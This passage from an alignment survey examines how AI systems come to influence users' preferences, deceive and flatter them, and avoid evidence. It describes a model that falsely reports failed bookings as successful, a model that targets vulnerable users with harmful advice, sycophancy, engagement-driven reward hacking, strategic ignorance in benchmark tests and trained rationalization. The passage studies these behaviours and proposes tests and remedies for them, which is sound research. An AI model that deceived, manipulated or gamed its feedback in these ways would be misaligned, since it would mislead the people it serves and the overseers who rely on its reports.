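An assistant that hides information may therefore be doing the best it can for the person. To look for a self-serving motive, an examiner can open channels in both directions, make sure that the person uses them, and then charge the assistant a small price for hiding anything. An aligned assistant that still pays should be doing so because the person then makes better choices by her own standards, which the examiner can check. (This test is an inference from Emmons and colleagues' theorems.)

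### When preferences themselves can change

Assistance games assume that the human's reward function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their dynamic-reward decision processes, θ stands for everything about a person that affects her judgments, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule

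T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a will move the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The same event can therefore be good by her standards today and bad by her standards tomorrow.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He starts out disliking them, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. If doing nothing counts as 0 and the system scores each step by Bob's standards at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

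−100 + 100(H − 1),

which is positive once H is at least 3. The system then always converts him, although he didn't want it to.

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by the standards of every person Bob could become. The mathematics cannot determine which standards should count. Many people would approve of the influence if the same numbers described a man who hates exercise until he takes it up.

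This can happen even when the learning process is not riggable. The system may know exactly what Bob wants at every moment and still gain by changing what he wants, much as Armstrong's agent gained by persuading a patient to consent to an operation.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for such a system.

| Objective | Whose standards judge each step | Main weakness |
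|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | Cannot help her improve on that path, and can still influence her |
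| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits quick tricks and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | The version of her that the designer considers right | Requires a contested choice, and can still influence her |
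| ParetoUD | Every version of her that is possible | Often permits only inaction |

A system that judges everything by a person's initial standards can still have reason to change her. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this initial ambition will push him to become one. He then hates it, with a reward of −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him. Likewise, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when such a system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one.

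Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead will offer clickbait, because people click on it before they learn to distrust the source. A system that plans further ahead can take that distrust into account, but it also has time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a setting with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always bring the change about.

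ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It first requires a policy π to be unambiguously desirable, which means that

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ

for every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that qualify, it then rules out any that another improves on for some θ without being worse for the rest. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory.

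Whether an option passes ParetoUD depends on what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose the traveller wants to save money and the coach is sold out, but the booking agent could talk her into caring about speed and then book the flight. The flight is worth 10 by her new standards and 0 by her old ones, while the train is worth 7 by either. If she would have booked the train herself, the flight fails because it is worse than the train by her old standards, and the agent can do no better than she would have done without it. If she would have stayed at home, which is worth 0 by either standard, both the flight and the train pass, and ParetoUD does not rank them. The agent may then still change her mind. (Applying ParetoUD to this example is an inference.) Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to define what doing nothing means for a real system.

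They conclude that designers must either add value very cautiously or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The eight objectives are not the only possible ones, so this pattern does not prove that no better objective exists.

### Training on users' feedback

Companies train chatbots partly on users' reactions, which serve as evidence of what users want. A chatbot's replies affect that evidence, even if the chatbot has no explicit beliefs about its goal.

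Early experiments used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Its reward depended on what the user thought had happened, whereas Emmons and colleagues' assistant turned logging on because its reward depended on whether the software worked.

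In another setting, simulated therapy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that advice, while treating other users properly. The safeguards had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but instead steered users away from booking. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

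Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to reason in writing before they answered. The models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit, but warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer. They designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiments show what training on such users' feedback can produce, not how often it happens.

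A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

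User ratings could hardly have revealed the fault, since the model had learned to win good ratings. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this change would discourage flattery that people come to resent, but not influence that leaves them satisfied.

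In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test at Meta that isolated the effect of one kind of feedback, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot give to its replies. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward for three otherwise identical chatbots. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

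| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbots therefore learned to say goodbye, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who had not tried to leave. Only about 0.1% of messages originally received a heart, so the 28% increase in hearts amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues limited this behavior by lowering the weight, but they regard a full solution as an open problem.

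Meta's later work relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments, and the developers eventually used predictions of users' behaviour only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues had argued that annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

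But changing the source of the feedback doesn't change the company's goal. Nie and colleagues aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight models they released did so in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Such tests cannot show whether a chatbot met its users' existing wants or created new ones.

Greater ability may make this problem worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user already believes. Bénabou and Tirole found the same pattern in people, whose self-serving errors do not shrink with intelligence.

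### Designers who influence the answers

Designers sometimes change people's answers on purpose. To train an agent on people's comparisons, designers have to assume a rule for how people's values determine their answers. If people follow a different rule, the agent learns the wrong goal. Designers usually respond by looking for a rule that better describes how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to follow the rule already built into the learner.

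Their participants compared short paths in a driving game, where players lost 1 point per move and gained 1 point for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one three-move path collects two coins but leads away from the goal, while another heads straight for it. The first path scores −1 and the second −3. A person who judges by the points earned so far prefers the first, while one who judges by how far each path departs from the best possible play prefers the second, because the extra moves will lose more points than the coins gain. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the person's choice.

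Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to shift people towards one rule or the other. Showing people the relevant score for each path worked for both rules, as did training them to calculate it. But when people trained on one game and then judged paths in another, only those who had learned to count points changed their answers significantly. The researchers suspect that the other rule was too tiring to apply.

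The lightest intervention changed only the wording of the question. Some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The question about immediate outcomes had a small but significant effect, and the one about decision-making did not. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards the decision-making rule instead. Each group in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

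In most cases, the learner then found reward functions that led to near-optimal play more often. One exception was the group trained to count points, whose answers fitted the assumed rule better but taught the learner less.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report this influence openly and aim to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. They could keep the goal fixed because they had taught it to the participants. Outside the laboratory, a designer doesn't know a person's reward function, so can't confirm that a new question changed only the person's answers and not the person's goals.

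An agent that words its own questions could use the same methods to make people's answers clearer or to get the answers that suit it. An examiner could distinguish the two by giving people a known goal, letting the agent choose the wording, and checking whether it learns that goal more accurately. The examiner should repeat the test with goals that are easy and hard for the agent to satisfy, since wording that favours the easy goal would look accurate whenever that goal happened to be the right one. (This test is an inference from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method.)

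## How to test a trained system for evidence avoidance

A designer wrote down the booking agent's beliefs, payoffs and update rule, so an examiner can find its faults by calculation. A language model has no such formula, so the examiner has to change the model's situation and see how its behavior changes.

Watching how a system responds to news is not enough to tell whether a motive is shaping its beliefs. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, in one natural model of motivated belief, everyone who leans towards a welcome conclusion has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who would hold the same beliefs after any signal. Comparing how two groups react to the same news therefore cannot show whether a motive is at work, even if a Bayesian explanation fits their reactions. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars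 now agree a test works only if the experimenter changes the motive itself.

In the hidden-information dictator game, more people avoid the information than choose selfishly when they know the payoffs, and earlier researchers often attributed this gap to self-image. The gap can understate the effect of self-image, because a selfish person may avoid the information to protect her self-image even though it would not change her choice. It can also overstate the effect, because a generous person may avoid the information through inattention. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) used a control group whose choices affected only other people's money and found, in six studies with 6,421 participants, that self-image had less than half the effect that the gap suggested.

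The equivalent for a machine is a matched task with the same evidence, in which no finding could prevent an outcome the system prefers.

### What to vary

An examiner can charge for evidence or make it free, attach a duty to act on whatever the system finds, and vary whether that duty threatens the system's preferred outcome. The examiner can then compare the reasons the system gives with the changes that actually alter its choice. The table pairs each explanation for skipping evidence with the change that should make the system look. (The pairing is an inference from the economic models.)

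| Why the system might skip evidence | Free evidence, no duty | Change that should make it look |
|---|---|---|
| Looking costs more than it is worth | Looks | Lower the price |
| A finding could force it to give up a preferred outcome | Looks | Remove the threat to that outcome |
| It avoids being responsible for what it knows | Looks | Remove the duty, even one that threatens nothing |
| Holding a certain belief is rewarding in itself | May skip | Remove the reward for the belief |
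| The answer would change its goal in a direction it can predict | May skip | Make the goals equally easy to satisfy |
| It does not notice the evidence | Skips | Point the evidence out |

Skipping evidence is often the right choice, so the examiner also needs to know how useful the evidence is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that calculates this. An agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated person knows the missing facts. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a program can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

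Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* for when an agent should ask about a person's preferences. The agent should act if one option is acceptable under every preference the person might have. It should ask if it could satisfy each possible preference but no single option satisfies them all. If it cannot satisfy the request at all, it should propose the smallest permitted change. So if a traveller would be happy with the train whatever their preferences turn out to be, a booking agent that doesn't ask about them is not avoiding evidence.

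### The SAFE benchmark

The closest match to this design is SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation), a September 2026 benchmark by Tafveez. Its predictions come from research on strategic ignorance in people. If models behave similarly, they should seek information less often when knowing it would create a duty or make a preferred action harder to justify.

The model plays a professional, such as a clinical director or a security lead, who has to decide whether to launch an AI system. It can inspect evidence of possible problems first, or launch without inspecting it. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150 and a cancelled one earns nothing. A model that inspects sees a finding, and then halts the launch, proceeds, or proceeds with a partial fix. Tafveez combined five professional settings, three probabilities of finding a problem, four levels of severity, five levels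 of cost and three ways of presenting the evidence. Each model went through the resulting 900 scenarios five times.

The table shows how often the models inspected a report that the prompt offered them directly.

| Model | Overall | From negligible to high severity | From 10% to 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
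| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity had the strongest effect, although the highest level also changed the kind of harm, from paperwork errors or reduced accuracy to bias against a protected group. The models also inspected less often as the points they had to give up to look rose from 0 to 60, except for Opus, which almost always looked.

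Tafveez contrasts the weak effect of probability with the models' explanations, which nearly always weigh expected costs and benefits. But it is hard to say how strong the effect should have been, because the prompts do not state how often a problem makes a launch fail. If it always does, a model that looks can halt instead of losing 150 points. Looking is then worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. If a problem ruins only half of launches, launching anyway loses just 25 points on average, and looking is worth at most 17.5 points. A model that assumed this would be right never to pay 30. (These calculations are inferences from the payoffs.)

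The models that inspected most often were not the most likely to halt after inspecting. Opus halted in 53% of the cases it inspected, compared with 74% for Sonnet and 71% for o3. Part of the difference is probably because Opus also inspected many cases where the finding was harmless. When the finding called for a halt, Opus and Sonnet always halted, and o3 halted 88% of the time.

### Separating duties from threats

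In a second experiment, Tafveez used 50 scenarios and separately varied the cost of looking and whether the model had to fix any problem it found before launching. Looking was either free or cost 60 points. Some of the prompts that required a fix also warned that it might delay or cancel the project.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
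| Free, with a duty that may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

All four models looked every time when looking created no duty and had no other downside. When Tafveez kept the duty but left out the warning about delay or cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. The duty alone therefore accounts for 14 points of o3's 60-percentage-point drop in inspection, and the warning for the other 46. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had inspected less in them, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates.

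A duty sometimes made models inspect more often. With a price of 60 points, adding the duty alone raised inspection from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Opus. Adding the warning as well raised it to 55% and 96%. A wish to avoid obligations would have lowered inspection. Tafveez suggests that the duty may have made inspection seem like a required procedure.

Tafveez concludes that the price of looking and threats to the payoff explain avoidance better than a preference for not knowing. GPT-5.5 and Opus fit this conclusion well, since they always took free evidence in both conditions in the table. Tafveez treats o3 as an exception because removing the duty changed its choice in 16 of 25 selected cases, compared with 2 of 25 for Sonnet and none of 23 for GPT-5.5.

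The exception may be larger than Tafveez allows. Dictators in the hidden-information game also avoid information because acting on it would cost them money, and few would avoid it if the duty to act cost them nothing. A model that turns down free evidence because a finding might force it to cancel is strategically ignorant in the economists' sense, even if it does so only to earn points. Avoiding evidence can earn points. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a problem that would ruin one launch in ten, and launching despite the problem is worth 75 points on average. If the model must cancel when it finds the problem, looking loses an average of 0.4 × 75 = 30 points. Because the duty removes the option of ignoring the finding, the evidence is no longer free in the sense that Good's theorem requires.

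### Stated reasons and actual causes

Tafveez then took cases in which models had skipped the evidence and edited one feature at a time. Making the evidence free led the models to look in 91% to 100% of these cases, and raising the severity did so in 79% to 100%. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% changed Opus's choice in 66% of cases, but changed the other models' choices in only 9% to 30%. Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in more than nine out of ten explanations but changed its choice in only three out of ten cases.

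Tafveez found the opposite mismatch after changing how the prompt described the evidence. Replacing the vague phrase "background materials" with a mention of a report that might exist gave no new information about the risk, but it changed 48% to 80% of the selected choices. The models mentioned it in only 20% to 68% of their explanations.

The models did not give strategic ignorance as a reason for their choices, but this is weak evidence that it played no role. The prompt had each model announce its decision before explaining it. The classifier also counted an explanation as strategic ignorance only if the model described not knowing as useful, and a model could easily leave that out.

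### Can the system foresee what looking will do?

A system can avoid evidence strategically only if it foresees the consequences of having it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this foresight with 60 short stories about time travel. The agent may read records before it travels back once to change something. Under one rule, reading only informs the agent, but under the other, whatever it has read stays true, so reading can prevent the change it needs to make.

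In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that people forget to load seven times in ten. If the agent travels back without checking, it can load the head itself and the dance goes ahead. If it first looks at a photo and sees the head still on its stand, it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Half the stories contain a trap like this. Claude Haiku 5.5 read the trap record 28% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 56%. All three played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects. After reading a trap, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the blocked change, so they could evidently apply the rule but did not do so before reading. DeepSeek Flash read the trap only 4% of the time. When every record was followed by a reminder that reading can make some changes impossible, the rates fell to 3% for Haiku,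 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet.

A model that always looks may therefore lack foresight and not motive. An examiner can check by repeating the test with a reminder of the consequences next to each piece of evidence. If avoidance appears only then, the system had a reason to avoid the evidence all along but had not worked it out. (Applying Zhang's result to avoidance tests is an inference. In the stories, leaving the trap unread is the correct choice.)

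Systems also miss evidence that nobody offers them. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on tasks where an email showed that the task was harmful, but the agents did not need to open it. They opened it in 0% of runs in one set and 6% in another, and carried out the harmful action in more than 90% of runs in both. The agent stopped in eight of the nine runs where it opened the email. Since the agents usually acted on the evidence when they had it, inattention explains their failure better than a wish not to know.

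Confirmation bias is another rival explanation. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies it in tasks where a model guesses a hidden rule and chooses which examples to test. A model that tests only examples it expects to fit will miss contrary evidence, even if it gains nothing from its guess being right. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched. The agents then opened less of the evidence against it, and accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points. When the hypothesis came from the user, the agents might also have been trusting the user or trying to please them, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

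### Evidence about the system's own goal

SAFE gives the model evidence about safety, not about its own goal. A finding may change whether the launch is a good idea, but the model's goal is still to earn the same points. A direct test for a preference-learning agent would give the agent evidence about what its goal should be, and would make some of the possible goals harder to achieve than others. Several experiments do part of this.

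One group concerns whether assistants ask people what they want. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), assistants averaged 24% for asking clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest at the time scored between 62% and 81%. An assistant may score low without wanting to avoid the answers. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows a clarifying question but not to the question itself. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Training a chatbot on that model's predictions could teach it not to ask.

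Older experiments let agents interfere with the feedback that defines their task. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), simulated agents collect apples in a world where the distance between two blocks encodes their feedback. Pushing one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, and pushing the other corrupts it for all later steps. *REALab* (2020), which describes the platform used in these experiments, counts agents as tampering if they cause more corruption than baseline agents do. It does not try to separate deliberate tampering from accidents in individual cases. The measure can therefore show that training encourages interference with evidence about the goal, but not whether the agent seeks a particular belief. The same difficulty arises with the language-model chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained to win simulated users' approval.

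Other studies examine models' goals but not how models handle evidence about those goals. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines conflicts in which a model can keep its goal only by doing harm. An examiner could adapt these conflicts by first letting the model choose whether to read a message that might change its goal.

### Training in a preference

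Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, changed the motive of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by using reinforcement learning to make it prefer certain answers. They then instructed it to do the opposite. Training rewarded a different behavior in each of five settings: compliance with harmful requests, risky choices, safe choices, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs.

The model reasoned in writing before it answered. In each of ten rounds, it produced 16 responses to every training question and learned from the ones with the highest and lowest scores. Howe and Carroll then gave it new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles that conflicted with its training. For example, they trained a model to prefer immediate payoffs, then told it to recommend whatever had the greatest long-term benefit.

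As training progressed, the model followed the constitution less in all five settings. More of its reasoning played down the principles or interpreted them to support the answer it had learned to give. In one case, its reasoning included the argument that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism. Howe and Carroll measured the trend by having a larger model rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). When one of the two researchers rated 50 of the same responses, the scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

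The experiment's main strength is that it trained copies of the same model to have opposite preferences. A copy trained to prefer safe options generated reasons to ignore instructions to take risks, and a copy trained to prefer risky options generated reasons to ignore instructions to play safe. No fixed bias in the original model can explain both results. The experiment is also closer than SAFE to the problem of learning goals, because the instructions the model reinterpreted were evidence of what people wanted from it.

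The evidence is still limited because Howe and Carroll used one small model and ran each experiment once. In four of the settings, the main test also had the model give its own view of the right answer before working through the constitution, which encourages justification after the fact. A stricter prompt that told the model simply to follow the constitution usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly.

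A model's motivated reasoning can mislead a smaller model that monitors it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found in *Catching rationalization in the act* that a model's internal activity can predict motivated reasoning before the written reasoning begins.

### Prompting a preference

Giving a model a motive through its prompt has worked less well. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. The models received the same information, cues and questions as the human participants. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law.

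If the cues affected models as they affect people, the models' average answers would rise and fall with people's across the experimental conditions. The correlations between the two sets of averages ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and none was strong. Many models also declined to give opinions, and only three of the ten answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to include them in all four comparisons. Asking for reasons or, in one study, adding demographic descriptions did not make the models respond like people.

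This result is compatible with Howe and Carroll's. Reminding people of their party works because it strengthens a loyalty they already have. A model without a party has no comparable loyalty, so the reminder gives it no motive. The replications therefore suggest that an examiner cannot create a motive by describing one, and that a test should use preferences the system acquired in training.

### Is "motivated" the right word?

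Howe and Carroll take their definition of motivated reasoning from psychology. Reasoning is motivated if the reasoner wants a particular outcome and works towards it, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps do not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could reason towards a desired conclusion and still report that reasoning accurately.

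The word "desired" may not fit Howe and Carroll's model. In the economic models, a person distorts her beliefs because she gains something from them, such as hope, confidence or a better opinion of herself. Reward shaped Howe and Carroll's model during training, but the model received nothing for its conclusions during the test, so it may have been reproducing a habit.

Some studies find signs of stable preferences in language models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. The models tended to choose shorter tasks when the work was tedious and avoided questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models became more likely to reject changes to themselves after being fine-tuned on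 statements about what a model is, although only in answers to hypothetical scenarios.

*The Value Axis* (2026) measured an internal signal associated with value in models before and after training them to pick a particular word from a list. The signal was strongest on that word in 21% of trials before training and 36% after. The researchers think it reflects the model's confidence that it is on the right track, not the appeal of the word. These studies provide evidence of preferences among tasks and of internal confidence, but they do not show that a model gains anything by believing one thing instead of another.

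For testing, a weaker definition is enough. A system's handling of evidence is motivated towards an outcome if it handles the same evidence differently when we change only which outcome its training rewards. Howe and Carroll's models meet this definition, which matches Bénabou and Tirole's first mark of motivated error, that the direction of the error changes with what would be useful. But a system that meets it may not behave like an anxious patient in other ways. For example, it may not give up reward to avoid news it has no use for, because it would do that only if it got a payoff from its beliefs themselves.

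### Reading a set of results

Suppose a company suspects that its trained booking assistant avoids finding out what travellers want. Booking a flight takes the assistant one step and booking a coach takes ten, so it may have learned to prefer flights. It can ask a traveller whether she cares about speed or cost. As in the earlier example, a truthful answer improves the booking by 3 points. In a control version, both bookings take one step. The table shows how often the assistant asks in 200 invented runs per cell.

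| Condition | Coach takes more work | Equal work |
|---|---|---|
| Free, assistant may disregard the answer | 96% | 97% |
| Free, assistant must follow the answer | 58% | 95% |
| Asking costs 2 points, may disregard | 70% | 72% |
| Asking costs 4 points, may disregard | 12% | 11% |

The first row shows that the assistant notices the question and will ask it, which counts against inattention. It also counts against the assistant being rewarded for believing that the traveller wants speed, and against its goal shifting predictably when it hears the answer. Either would give the assistant a reason not to ask, even when it could disregard the reply.

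The assistant asks less often when asking deducts more points, but this doesn't suggest a motive for avoiding the answer. If an answer is worth 3 points, asking is worthwhile when it deducts 2 points but not when it deducts 4, so the assistant is right to ask rarely in the last row. In the third row, it doesn't ask about 30% of the time even though asking is worthwhile, but it does so just as often when the coach takes no extra work.

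The motive appears in the second row. Having to follow the answer reduces asking by 38 percentage points when the coach takes more work, but by only 2 points when it doesn't, so the requirement alone has almost no effect. The 36-point difference, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, is the effect of the prospect of extra work.

The examiner should next check what the assistant does with answers it is free to ignore. Suppose that after hearing "cost", it books the coach 97% of the time in the control version but only 55% of the time when the coach takes more work. The 96% in the first row is then much less reassuring, because the assistant doesn't need to avoid an answer it can ignore. The economic models predict this substitution between avoidance and distortion.

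Suppose also that when the assistant doesn't ask, it mentions saving the traveller's time in 90% of its explanations and the work of booking a coach in 3%. The examiner takes the cases where the assistant had to follow the answer and didn't ask, and reduces the coach booking to one step. The assistant now asks in 80% of them. Because its choices vary from run to run, the examiner also repeats the same cases unchanged, and the assistant asks in 30%. The edit raises the rate of asking by about 50 percentage points, even though the assistant almost never gave the extra work as a reason.

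The best explanation is that the assistant avoids answers that would commit it to more work. To find out whether training caused this, the company could train a second version for which the coach is the quick booking and the flight takes ten steps. It could then give both versions travellers whose profiles suggest a preference for "cost" or "speed". If training is the cause, the original should ask least often when the profile suggests "cost", and the second version when it suggests "speed". If both ask least often when the profile suggests "cost", the aversion to coaches is probably not caused by the work involved.

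## How to remove the incentive, and what each remedy costs

Some failures are simple to repair. If an agent gets a bonus for what it believes, the designer can remove the bonus. If it judges its later actions by its present values, the designer can make it use the values it will hold when it acts. But the second repair turns the naive Cake or Death agent into the sophisticated one, which avoids an answer when it can predict that the answer will give it a harder goal. Most theoretical work on remedies addresses this avoidance.

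### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual learning with an envelope. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that reward function, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the reward function itself. The designer can prevent the agent from choosing its own reward function by referring to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

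Any learning process ρ can be converted in this way. The designer chooses a default policy π and defines the goal by what ρ would have concluded if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

Here μ is the environment, which includes how people would answer. h ranges over complete histories, and η_π is the resulting rule for assigning goals to environments. The policy the agent actually follows doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The agent's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, and therefore what its goal is, but they can't change that goal.

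Suppose the default in Cake or Death is to ask. The person would certainly say "cake", so cake is the goal whether or not the agent asks. The agent bakes one cake and scores 1 either way, so it would not sacrifice any score to avoid the question. In all four gridworld set-ups, counterfactual agents did at least as well as standard ones when judged by the mother's answer.

The default can be a bad way to behave as long as it is a good way to learn. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 point whenever it asks for ID. Staff check 1% of people at random, and the robot loses 1 point if they find that it misjudged someone's age. The robot gives everybody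 a wristband, because the risk of a penalty is under 1% and each wristband lets it earn a point at the bar.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy rewards the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. Checking everyone would lose points overall, but it would identify the adults correctly. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It still makes mistakes, since a third of those who look adult are under 18. Checking someone's ID would improve its decision by only a third of a point on average, which is less than the penalty for checking, so it doesn't check. It no longer has a reason to manipulate the evidence, but it will gather more only if the designer lowers the penalty for checking or raises the penalty for mistakes.

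### What counterfactual learning needs

A poor default can prevent the agent from learning anything. If the default in Cake or Death is to act without asking, no answer would have arrived under that default, so the odds stay even. The agent then causes three deaths even if the person has just told it to bake a cake. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, point out that such an agent can't request the information it needs and depends on the default policy to produce relevant evidence.

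The agent also needs a model of what would have happened if it had taken its default action. Suppose the booking agent's default is to send the traveller a blank form, but it sends one with "speed" already ticked. When the form comes back, the agent has to work out how she would have answered a blank one. If it underestimates how many people keep a ticked answer, its tick still influences what it learns.

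Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can learn this model from data if people's answers have stable causes that work the same way under both policies. They see this as an advantage over inferring the true reward function directly by Bayes' rule, which requires the designer to specify how people's behaviour depends on their goals. The agent can't learn that connection because it never observes the true reward. Both methods can require a lot of computation, and counterfactual learning still requires the designer to define terms such as "asking".

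Everitt and colleagues warn that counterfactual learning can also make an agent disregard a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. Suppose the default is to ask a traveller once for her priority and book nothing, and she would have answered "cost". The agent books her an overnight coach, which she hates, and she asks for speed next time. She would never have taken the coach under the default, so the agent ignores her request and keeps booking coaches. The agent may also interrogate people by force, because it still has an incentive to learn about its goal.

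Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the method unsuitable when people need actual control over the agent. They propose another version that depends on a real event. At the concert, staff would check some people's IDs, and only drinks served to those people would affect the robot's score. The robot can't tell in advance whose ID they will check, so it has a reason to judge everyone's age honestly.

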